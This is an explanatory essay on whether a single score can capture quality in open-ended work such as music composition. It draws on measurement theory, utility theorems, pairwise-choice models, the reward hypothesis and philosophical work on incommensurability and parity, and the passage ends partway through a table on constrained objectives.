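# Can one number summarise performance on an open-ended task?

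## Open-ended tasks and what a score is asked to do

An open-ended task, such as composing a song, writing an essay or designing a poster, has many acceptable results and no answer key. People still put numbers on such work. Competition juries rank pieces, listeners give star ratings, and examiners award marks. A mark is the number or grade an examiner gives a piece of work, or an aggregate of several. Each of these numbers is a scalar, which means a single number rather than a list. Measurement theory, psychology and education all bear on how much a scalar can convey about a piece of music, and now that software also composes, the question matters to people who evaluate AI systems too.

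### A sum and a song

The sum 7,823 + 4,567 has one right answer, 12,390, and anyone who can add can check it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses this sum to argue that no finite book could list every arithmetic problem, while a short procedure for adding and carrying covers them all. An answer key can therefore be a procedure instead of a list, but neither exists for judging a song.

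A task can have many acceptable results without being open-ended. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, describe tasks in which an instruction specifies a set of goal states and a software agent succeeds by reaching any of them. One such instruction asks for a green triangle west of a red circle. Many arrangements satisfy it, and a program can check each one. There is no such test for the song. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, report the same problem for software that generates music, where there is usually no unique correct result to compare against. They also note that some requirements can still be checked, since a system meant to write chorales has failed if it produces a symphony, however beautiful.

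*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws the line elsewhere. It calls a task open-ended whenever the system has to generate an answer instead of choosing one from a list, so the sum above becomes open-ended if the system has to write the total itself. In this framework, a task needs a judge when success has no mathematical definition and nobody has written down the right answers beforehand, which is closer to the difficulty with songs. The judge is the observer, who may be a listener, an examiner, a juror, a customer or an automated grader.

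The observer's job is hard for two separate reasons. A song has several qualities, and observers differ.

Lerch and colleagues call aesthetic quality a catch-all for balance, complexity, novelty and much else, yet researchers mostly measure it by asking listeners how much they like the piece. They also discuss a review of 40 music-generation studies that reduced the criteria to eight (a criterion is one respect in which an observer judges a result). Even those eight overlap, since "melodiousness" concerns whether the notes relate naturally and "naturalness" is a separate criterion. Still, two systems can score about the same on one criterion and differently on another. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had working designers and other creative professionals rate AI-generated images, videos and web pages. For advertising images at the final, polishing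 stage, two image generators scored 4.00 and 4.03 on following the instructions, but 3.90 and 2.97 on visual appeal.

Reviewers in the same study disagreed about an advertising image. One found it "editorial and stylish", another thought it heavy and cheap-looking, and the scores for its visual appeal ran from 1 to 4. The study had five evaluators in each field, so this example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is. Some of the variation has a known source. Lerch and colleagues point out that musical training changes how people judge music.

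Either difficulty can exist without the other. Someone who composes only for himself has nobody to disagree with, but he must still decide whether a clever tune with clumsy harmony is better than a polished dull one. A thousand people will give different answers even if they rate only the loudness of a chord. So solving one difficulty may not solve the other. For example, a larger jury would still have to decide how much originality should count.

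### Three pieces, two listeners

Suppose three composers each write a piece to the same brief, a written description of what they must produce, for whom and under what constraints. An observer scores each piece out of 10 for craft, originality and fit to the brief.

| Piece | Craft | Originality | Fit to the brief | Plain average | Listener 1 | Listener 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
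| B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.75 |

The three criterion scores in each row, kept separate, are that piece's profile. The last three columns hold composite scores, each a single number calculated from several by a stated rule.

Piece C is easy to deal with. A equals it on originality and beats it on craft and fit; B equals it on fit and beats it on craft and originality. One result dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so A and B each dominate C. Every sensible rule puts C last, and nobody has to settle how much craft matters in order to see that. (A rule that went only by each piece's weakest score would tie A with C at 4, which is a mark against using that rule alone.)

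Neither A nor B dominates the other, and the plain average doesn't separate them, because both average 7.0. Averaging allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, as A's 9 for craft makes up for its 4 for originality. The nine scores in the table don't show whether craft should make up for originality, or at what rate, so any verdict between A and B depends on the rule used to compare them.

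The two listeners use different rules. A weight is the factor by which a rule multiplies a criterion's score. Listener 1 gives craft half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each, so A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 7.5, and B gets 6.75. Listener 2 gives originality half the weight and the others a quarter each, and arrives at 6.25 for A and 7.5 for B. In general, when the weights add up to one,

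A's lead over B = 3 × (craft weight) + 2 × (fit weight) − 5 × (originality weight).

A and B tie when the weights are equal. Giving originality slightly more weight puts B ahead, and giving it slightly less puts A ahead.

The two listeners agree on every criterion score in the table but want different things from a piece of music. Real listeners would also disagree about the scores themselves, such as whether B deserves its 9, so the example understates the problem.

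### What the numbers allow one to infer

All this arithmetic treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. That assumption needs a defence.

The usual vocabulary for discussing what information a score carries comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers without losing information.

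On an ordinal scale only the order means anything. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the stock example, and any relabelling that keeps the minerals in order is as good as the original. On an interval scale differences mean something as well, so one may multiply all the values by a positive constant and add another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no more than that. A ratio scale has a true zero, and only multiplication is harmless, as in going from inches to centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard warning about confusing the last two: an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. (Stevens had a further kind, the nominal scale, where numbers are mere labels like those on football shirts.)

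Stevens concluded from this that one should rely only on statistics that do not change when someone switches between legitimate versions of a scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains this rule with the example of length, for which inches and centimetres are equally legitimate.

If the scores are only ordinal, we can relabel every 6 in the table as a 7 without changing the order, since 7 still falls between 5 and 8. But B's average then rises to 7.67 while A's stays at 7.0, so they no longer tie. Listener 1, who preferred A, now scores both pieces 7.5. If we relabel the 6s as 5.5 instead, A has the higher plain average. C is still last under both relabellings, because dominance depends only on the order within each criterion.

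If the scores form an interval scale, comparisons between the averages still hold when the scale is stretched, provided all three criteria are stretched equally. Stretching the craft scale alone would give craft more weight. Ratios of originality scores mean little without some idea of what zero originality is. B's 9 for originality is 2.25 times A's 4, but if the scale ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the same judgements would be scored 10 and 5, a ratio of 2.

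Marks out of 10 are probably an ordinal scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that averaging them was strictly improper, but he did not want to ban the practice because it so often led to useful results. He warned that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some statisticians dislike his whole classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. One can agree with them that averages should not be banned and still find the relabelling test useful, since it shows that the ranking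 of A above B depends on how the marks are spaced, while C comes last either way.

### What people want a score for

How much this matters depends on what the number is for. A jury awarding one prize needs a ranking and can ignore the gaps between scores. An examiner who passes or fails candidates needs to know only whether each one reached the pass mark, but this can be the harshest use of a score. With a pass mark of 7, listener 1 passes A and fails B, and listener 2 does the reverse.

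The composite is close to useless as feedback. The composer of A learns much more from a 4 for originality than from an overall 7.0. Carro and colleagues similarly argue that a ranking of AI systems by one quality number is easy to act on, but that knowing when and why a system fails is often more important. Tracking progress requires steps of a known size and a scoring rule that stays the same from year to year. Even then, a rise in the average from 7 to 8 could mean one more point on every criterion or three more on a single one.

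The most demanding use of a score is as a training target, where a developer repeatedly adjusts a system to raise it. Qualities the score leaves out can be lost, because the training does not reward them. Lerch and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both cite Goodhart's law here, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026), on training image generators, gives a related reason not to judge outputs only as better or worse. An expert may praise a painting's focal point and fault its blurred edges.

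The concept of reliability, from educational and psychological testing, helps to sort good scores from bad ones. Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with another observer or on another occasion. By that standard, disagreement between markers is a defect, and AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for testing, lists variation among qualified raters as a source of error. Hopkins and colleagues instead regard much of the professional disagreement about creative work as a real difference in taste.

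Both can be right, because it depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Testers call that the construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. If the construct is quality under weights that the client fixed in advance, the gap between 7.5 and 6.25 for piece A is error, and better instructions should reduce it. If the construct is instead what each listener wants to hear, the gap is a finding about how their preferences differ.

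Validity is how well a score supports a particular interpretation or use. Shepard (2016) defends including both in one definition, against critics who would separate what a score means from what people do with it. The joint definition works well for the running example. Listener 1's 7.5 for A is decent evidence that listener 1 would choose A over B, but poor evidence that A is the better piece of music and no evidence that listener 2 should buy it. *Position* (2025), on the evaluation of generative AI, concludes that anyone who uses a measuring instrument in a new setting has to re-examine its validity.

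A score can be perfectly reliable without being valid. A program that compares the pitch statistics of generated music with those of human music gives the same music the same score every time. But as Lerch and colleagues note, a system could get full marks from such a program by copying its training music.

### Four positions

Decision theorists use representation theorems to prove that one number can always represent an observer's preferences if those preferences are consistent. Listeners 1 and 2 can therefore each give every piece a single number that represents their own preferences, but their numbers differ.

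Opponents of the single number argue that any single score discards what the profile shows and hides whose taste set the weights. Hopkins and colleagues similarly argue that one quality metric loses the most useful information, which is where a system must be correct and where it should leave room for the user's taste.

People who build marks and indices hold that a composite score captures part of what it summarises, and that this is often enough to be useful. A current example is *BlenderWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents that create 3D work. Half of each task's score comes from weighted yes-or-no decisions on a rubric (a written list of criteria, with levels or points, that observers apply when scoring) and half from eight quality ratings between 1 and 10. The even split is meant to give equal emphasis to meeting the requirements and to overall aesthetic quality.

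The remaining proposal is to write an observer's preferences into the task, which makes the result depend less on who judges. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) states that an objective theory of good art must include the observer as a parameter. Its example is Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which is less popular than certain pop tunes but tends to please people who have learned its concepts and constraints. "Is this a good piece?" then becomes "Is this a good piece for listeners with that training?" This question still can't be settled the way a sum can, but two strangers could put it to the same listeners.

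## The case that one number always exists

People who hold this view start with choices and leave criteria for later. A listener can usually pick one of two pieces even if he can't say how much originality is worth relative to craft, and in picking he makes the trade-off for that pair. If he can do this for every pair in a finite collection, and his choices never form a cycle, he has put the pieces in order, and numbers can record that order. Some infinite collections need a further condition. For a finite collection, anyone who denies that the number exists has to argue that the listener can't compare some of the pieces or that his preferences form a cycle. Opponents of the single number point out that real listeners sometimes fail in one of these ways, but they have little to object to when a listener can compare every pair consistently.

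### Counting what a piece beats

The argument needs two conditions. Completeness means that, for any two pieces, the observer either prefers one or likes them equally. Transitivity means that if he finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then he finds X at least as good as Z.

For a finite collection of pieces, these conditions are enough. Each piece's score can be the number of pieces in the collection, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as every piece counted in Y's score, so X's score can't be lower. If X is strictly better than Y, X's score also counts X itself, which Y's score does not, so X scores higher.

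Listener 1 preferred A to B and B to C, so the pieces get scores of 3, 2 and 1. His composite scores of 7.5, 6.75 and 5.0 record the same order equally well. The scale is ordinal, so the equal gaps between 3, 2 and 1 have no meaning. The scores are still a compact record, since forty numbers can store a listener's preferences for all 780 pairs of forty pieces.

The result also holds for an infinite collection, as long as the pieces can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The listener scores them in that order, starting with 0 for the first. A new piece that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. If it is better than all the earlier pieces it gets a higher number than any of them, and if it is worse than all of them it gets a lower one. Otherwise it gets a fraction between the scores of the pieces ranked just above and just below it. Such a fraction always exists, so the listener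 never has to revise an earlier score. Every digital recording is a finite string of zeros and ones, and all such strings can be listed, shortest first. A consistent listener's ranking of all possible digital recordings can therefore be expressed as numerical scores.

### A continuum of pieces

The pieces can't all be listed if they can vary continuously. For example, if any real number counts as a tempo, there are too many tempos between 60 and 180 beats per minute to list.

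The economist Gerard Debreu dealt with this case in 1954. Debreu (1984), in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, his Nobel lecture, calls a function u a utility function if

y is at least as good as x exactly when u(y) ≥ u(x).

He also gives the exact condition for a continuous utility function to exist. The set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is at least as good as x must be closed, which means that if a sequence of such pairs approaches a limit, the limit is also such a pair. This rules out sudden jumps in preference. For example, if a listener likes a string arrangement at least as much as a brass one at every tempo below 120, he must still like it at least as much at exactly 120.

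Lexicographic preferences do jump. They work like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A listener might rank pieces by craft and use originality only to break exact ties. His order is complete and transitive, but if both qualities can take any real value from 0 to 10, no assignment of numbers to pieces can represent it, not even a discontinuous one. At each level of craft, the piece with originality 10 needs a higher number than the piece with originality 0, which leaves an interval between the two. The intervals for different levels of craft can't overlap, because every piece at the higher level beats every piece at the lower one. Each interval contains a fraction, so each level of craft would need a fraction of its own. That is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions.

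The exception arises only if marks can take any value on a continuous scale. If this listener gives whole marks from 0 to 10, then 11 × craft + originality represents his preferences exactly, and pieces A, B and C score 103, 75 and 59. No juror measures craft to infinitely many decimal places, so a single number can represent the preferences of a juror who won't trade craft for anything, as long as craft has a large enough weight.

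### When the number is a sum

The number need not be a weighted average of marks, or a sum of any kind. A listener might enjoy original ideas in well-crafted pieces but dislike them in badly crafted ones. If two pieces both have craft 9, he prefers the one with originality 9 to the one with originality 4, but if both have craft 3, he prefers the one with originality 4. No sum can match both preferences, because it would have to give originality 9 more points than originality 4 for the first and fewer for the second. His ranking can still be complete and transitive, in which case he has a utility function, but it isn't a sum of separate scores for each criterion.

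In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960, Debreu (2013) covers the case where the number does split into a sum of one function per criterion. If at least three criteria matter and preferences are continuous, it splits whenever the criteria are independent, meaning that the ranking on any group of criteria stays the same regardless of where the others stand. For example, the listener must rank combinations of craft and originality the same way whether fit to the brief is fixed at 6 or 8. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed a similar theory, which they published in 1964 as additive conjoint measurement.

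With only two criteria, independence isn't enough, and the preferences must also satisfy a cancellation condition. For example, if pieces are rated as (craft, originality) and a listener prefers (8, 5) to (7, 6) and (7, 7) to (9, 5), then he must also prefer (8, 7) to (9, 6). Each of the first two preferences is an inequality between sums of a craft term and an originality term. When the inequalities are added, the terms for craft 7 and originality 5 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third preference.

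The theory also helps with the spacing of marks, which we take for granted when we use a plain average. Suppose the listener is indifferent between (7, 4) and (6, 5). For him the step from 6 to 7 in craft is worth the same as the step from 4 to 5 in originality. If he is also indifferent between (8, 4) and (7, 5), the step from 7 to 8 in craft is worth that same originality step, so the two craft steps are equal. The spacing comes from his trade-offs, without his having to judge the size of any step. Under the theory's full assumptions, only the zero points and a common unit remain arbitrary. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give an example close to music, the loudness of a tone as the joint effect of its intensity and frequency.

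The assumptions are demanding, though. Debreu's version needs criteria that vary continuously. Luce and Tukey's algebraic version assumes that a change on one criterion can be offset by a change on another, and Wakker argues that the algebraic approach is better in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988). A jury with a handful of pieces has neither continuous variation nor an offsetting change for every case. Even where a sum fits, many other sums may fit equally well, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* is an attempt to work out when a finite set determines the scales. Listener 1's ranking of three pieces doesn't determine them, because any positive weights that put A ahead of B will reproduce it.

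### Gambles between pieces

Debreu's 1960 paper describes two other ways to get meaningful differences, both involving chance. The better-known one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who asked the observer to choose between gambles.

Suppose a concert organiser lets listener 1 choose between hearing B for certain and entering a draw that gives him A with probability p and C otherwise. At p = 1 he takes the draw, since he prefers A to B, and at p = 0 he takes B. Somewhere in between he should be indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, and we fix A at 1 and C at 0, then B gets 0.8, and the gap between B and C is four times the gap between A and B.

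Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms about preferences between such gambles. The first two are completeness and transitivity again. The third, continuity, guarantees that the break-even probability exists. The fourth, independence, requires that if the listener prefers A to B, he also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C, because C is equally likely either way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that independence once made people sceptical of the whole theorem. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in order of preference. The resulting utilities form an interval scale.

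This makes it possible to check composite scores. Listener 1's composites are 7.5 for A, 6.75 for B and 5.0 for C. B lies 70% of the way from C to A, so he ought to be indifferent at p = 0.7. If he is indifferent only at p = 0.8, the composite ranks the three correctly but spaces them wrongly. However, a cautious listener will also require a higher p. The method measures how he chooses under risk, so it can't separate his caution from how much better A sounds to him.

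### Scores from pairwise choices

The other method based on chance uses only repeated choices, without gambles or criteria. People don't always make the same choice between two pieces every time, and how often someone picks A over B can indicate how far apart the two are.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each piece a positive strength s and assumes that

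probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a listener hears each pair of pieces 30 times, on separate occasions, and says only which one he prefers.

| Pair | Wins for the first piece | Wins for the second piece |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 | 10 |
| B against C | 20 | 10 |
| A against C | 24 | 6 |

The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit both results. They also predict odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, or 24 wins in 30, as in the last row. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. Chess ratings put such strengths on a logarithmic scale. If a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, A is about 120 points ahead of B and 241 ahead of C. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a proposal to rate AI systems this way from their results against each other on many tasks.

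The model can fail because real odds don't have to multiply like this. If A had beaten C only 15 times out of 30, no set of strengths would match all three rows, and the model could only approximate them. A program would still print three scores, so it is worth checking their predictions against the counts before trusting them.

I'm more worried about who made the choices. Suppose 30 different listeners each compare A with B once, and 20 choose A. That could mean that all of them slightly favour A, or that 20 firmly prefer A and 10 firmly prefer B. The strengths come out the same in both cases, but a composer would want to know which it was.

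### The reward hypothesis

So far the observer has ranked finished pieces. The reward hypothesis is broader and covers anything a system might try to achieve. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. If the hypothesis is true, composing well is also a matter of maximising reward.

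Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe an agent's life as a history, an alternating sequence of observations and actions, and treat a goal as an observer's preference between probability distributions over histories. One way of behaving is better than another if, from some point on, the observer always prefers the histories it tends to produce.

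The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history a utility. These utilities are easy to turn into rewards, by making the reward for each step the change in utility. If a composer writes a piece in three sections, with utilities of 2, 3 and 5 after each, the rewards are 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5. But the reward for the last section depends on everything that came before it, so calculating it requires a record of the entire piece. Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

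For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. The axiom requires that the preference for "t, then A" over "t, then B" be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. (They state this through gambles, since a bare ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is.) They then prove that all five axioms hold exactly when the utility of a history has the form

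u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t, h is the rest of the history, and an empty history has utility 0. If three steps earn 1, 2 and 3 and γ is always 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23. When preferences satisfy the axioms, an efficient algorithm can construct r and γ from them.

Music can conflict with the fifth axiom if the steps are notes or phrases. A listener may want a piece to end with the theme that opened it. He then prefers ending X to ending Y after opening X, and Y to X after opening Y. The axiom allows an opening to weaken or remove a preference between endings, but not to reverse it. Bowling and colleagues analyse an abstract example with the same structure, from earlier work by Abel and others, and attribute the problem to this axiom.

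A second version of the theorem can handle the theme's return. In this version the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and who sends the agent its rewards. A designer who hears the finished piece as a single observation can give one reward at the end, covering the whole piece, and none before. But that reward is the designer's score for the piece, so the hypothesis, applied to composing, still relies on an observer who can rate the piece with a single number.

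The authors don't claim that every goal satisfies their axioms. They call the result neither an affirmation nor a refutation, and critics have proposed goals that violate one axiom or another. The result does give defenders of the single number a precise list of axioms, at least one of which such a critic has to reject.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used scalar reward to build a single number for intelligence itself. Their score measures how well an agent does across every task that a computer program could define:

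Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which must stay below a fixed limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

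Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. It is still useful as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use it to give some formal grounding to the idea of machines far more intelligent than people. They say they don't mean it literally.

The hard part of scoring a composition is in V, because each environment in this theory consists of dynamics and a reward function that already returns a scalar. In one environment, the task might be to write a song, with listener 1's score as the reward. Another might set the same task but use listener 2's score. If programs can reproduce both listeners' tastes, the sum includes both environments. The formula provides no musical basis for choosing between them, and it doesn't specify how much originality should count for either listener.

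The weights make this measure even less suitable for judging music. A reward function that counts the notes in C major needs a much shorter program than one that reproduces a person's taste, and an environment that takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe gets 2^1000 times the weight. That may be defensible in a test of general learning ability, but it would be absurd in a composition prize. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the more general objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems meant to be useful in this one. They mention limiting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, but someone would have to decide which tasks qualify.

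### One observer at a time

No single utility function can represent the preferences of both listener 1 and listener 2, because it would have to give A both a higher and a lower number than B. The representation theorems apply to one consistent order at a time. They don't imply that two listeners have the same order, or that there is a right way to merge two different orders.

The theorems also don't make the number easy to find. If each note can be any of twelve pitches, there are about 185 quadrillion sixteen-note melodies. The collection is finite, so a listener with complete and transitive preferences over it has a score for every melody. The counting method finds one melody's score by comparing it with all the others, which would take almost six billion years at one comparison a second. A rule that predicted the listener's preferences from features of the melody would be much quicker,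 but the listener may not be able to state one, and the theorems don't require it.

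## The case that no single number will do

The counting method requires a verdict on every pair of pieces. "I like them equally" counts as a verdict, since equal pieces can share a number. Critics of the single number think that a listener who finds neither piece better often means something other than that they are equal, and that this can't be represented by a number. They also argue that a group of listeners can have no ranking of the pieces even when every member has one.

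### A small improvement

Suppose a listener has no particular weights in mind for polish and originality. He has heard two pieces several times, A, which is more polished, and B, which is more original, and finds neither better. The composer of A then repairs one awkward bar. The repaired version, A+, is clearly better than A, but the listener still doesn't find it better than B.

Suppose neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but neither better nor worse than B. A and B can't be equally good, because then A+ would also be better than B. A single number can't represent this. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so B would need the same number as both A and A+. But A+ needs a higher number than A because it is better.

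Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example, in which a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the argument predates Raz's example. R. Duncan Luce, one of the inventors of additive conjoint measurement, presented a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The encyclopedia calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. A listener who finds two pieces incommensurable violates completeness, so the representation theorems don't apply to him.

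One could still score the pieces for him. If each piece's score is the number of pieces it beats, A+ gets 1, and A and B get 0. These scores reflect every preference he has, but they also put A+ above B, which is a preference he doesn't have.

### Perhaps he just can't tell

Defenders of a single number can reply that either one piece is better or the two are exactly equal, but the listener doesn't know which, because very different things are hard to compare and people make mistakes. If so, the number exists and the listener is only unsure what it is.

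Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant and is the authority on how things taste to her, so it would be odd to insist that one of them tastes better to her but that she can never find out. Chang reports an objection from Jeff McMahan, who found with whiskeys that your memory of the first drink is fading by the time you get to the second. She therefore switches to an example of two dresses hanging side by side. Music has the same problem as the whiskey, since nobody can usefully listen to two pieces at once.

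The coffee drinker is an authority only on what she likes. A jury deciding which piece is *better* can be wrong, and Chang uses a different example for that case. A philosophy department compares the written work of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The committee reads everything, collects opinions from around the world, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and hasn't merely failed to find a winner. Anyone who still insists that the committee just doesn't know who is more talented has to explain why careful judges keep making the same mistake.

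Watching what people choose can show how well one number predicts their choices, but it can't settle the philosophical question of whether a single scale underlies them. Suppose the listener has to pick a piece from each pair 30 times. He splits A against B 15 to 15, and picks A+ over A 27 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, he should then pick A+ over B 27 times as well. If he picks it only 16 times, the model is wrong for this listener. But a defender of the single number can reply that judgements between unlike pieces are noisier than judgements between two versions of the same piece, and that a single scale still underlies both.

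The appeal to ignorance seems weak when the question is what a listener enjoys. It could be correct when a jury is judging quality, though Chang is right that it needs an explanation to go with it.

### Perhaps "better" is vague

The other reply is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some people are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because the word has no sharp boundary. The philosopher John Broome and others think that hard comparisons are borderline cases of "better", so that "A is better than B" is neither true nor false.

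The small-improvement argument can't rule out vagueness by itself. *The small improvement argument* (2008), an article in the journal *Synthese*, makes this criticism, and Chang has since accepted it. She says this is why she argues separately against vagueness. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on that principle.

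However this dispute ends, vagueness doesn't bring back the single number. We can make a vague word precise in several ways. One precise version of "better" might rank A+ above B, and another might rank B above A+. Each version gives a complete ranking with its own scores, but nothing about the listener makes one version the right one, so we are left with several scales. Only the other reply, ignorance, leaves exactly one correct scale.

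### On a par

Chang thinks that we can compare A and B even if they are incommensurable, and that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par.

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose that neither is more creative and that they aren't equally creative. Now imagine a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the dreadful Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang then assumes that one small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable. If we apply this assumption at each step back up the line, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, there must be another.

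This has the same structure as the paradox that removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang recognises the resemblance but argues that the cases differ. Not everyone agrees, and I wouldn't rely much on the sculptor example alone.

The encyclopedia summarises a simpler account of parity by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. One piece is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two pieces are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. This suits a music jury well, because one juror may prefer A and another B without either making a mistake. A juror who puts C first would need to justify that choice, since both A and B dominate C.

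Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, doubts that many comparisons are worth making. She thinks that ranking all works of art by their intrinsic aesthetic value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying", and that a comparison may have no true answer if it serves no practical purpose. Chang answers that people sometimes do have to compare such things. For example, a jury with one prize to award has to compare the entries.

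### Merging scores too early

One can also object to a single number even when everything it combines can be measured on a common scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a response to David Silver and colleagues, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, and that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

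Vamplew and colleagues first point out that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three pieces have these scores for craft and originality: (9, 2), (2, 9) and (5, 5). No piece beats another on both. If w is the weight on craft and 1 − w the weight on originality, the first piece scores 2 + 7w, the second 9 − 7w and the third always 5. At least one of the first two always scores 5.5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced piece, even for a buyer who wants balance.

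That is a good reason to distrust weighted sums, but other scalars can rank the balanced piece first. Multiplying the two scores, for example, gives 18, 18 and 25. Vamplew and colleagues also say that a scalar can't represent lexicographic preferences, but as we saw, this is true only if the criteria vary continuously.

Their argument about timing is stronger. Suppose a developer trains a composing system on listener 1's composite score. For piece A the system receives only 7.5, the same signal it would receive for a piece with 7.5 on all three criteria. If the client then adopts listener 2's weights, A's score falls to 6.25 while the other piece's stays at 7.5. These new scores can't be calculated from the stored composites, so somebody has to judge the pieces again. A system that had kept the profiles could calculate them without new judgments.

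Vamplew and colleagues therefore want systems to learn from several rewards at once. Such a system would work out in advance the best behaviour for each possible trade-off between the rewards. It would then follow the behaviour that suits the current trade-off and let an overseer review the outcome. If the result was disappointing, the overseer could see which trade-off had produced it and what a different one would have led to. They argue that the weights on different rewards change even within one animal. One region of the brain may represent value in something like a common currency, but food is worth more when the animal is hungry and water is worth more when it is thirsty. A listener's preferences can change in the same way, from a lullaby at midnight to a march at noon.

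Bowling and colleagues consider the general worry about multiple objectives, using the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that rewards with several dimensions can express goals that a scalar reward can't, but reply that such goals violate at least one of their axioms. They work through a case where the aim is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit.

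The problem arises, for example, when a client commissions many pieces of music and wants as much originality as possible, provided that the average fit to the brief is at least 6.

| Supply | Average originality | Average fit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| All Y | 9 | 4 | No |
| Half X, half Z | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Half Y, half Z | 7 | 6.5 | Yes |

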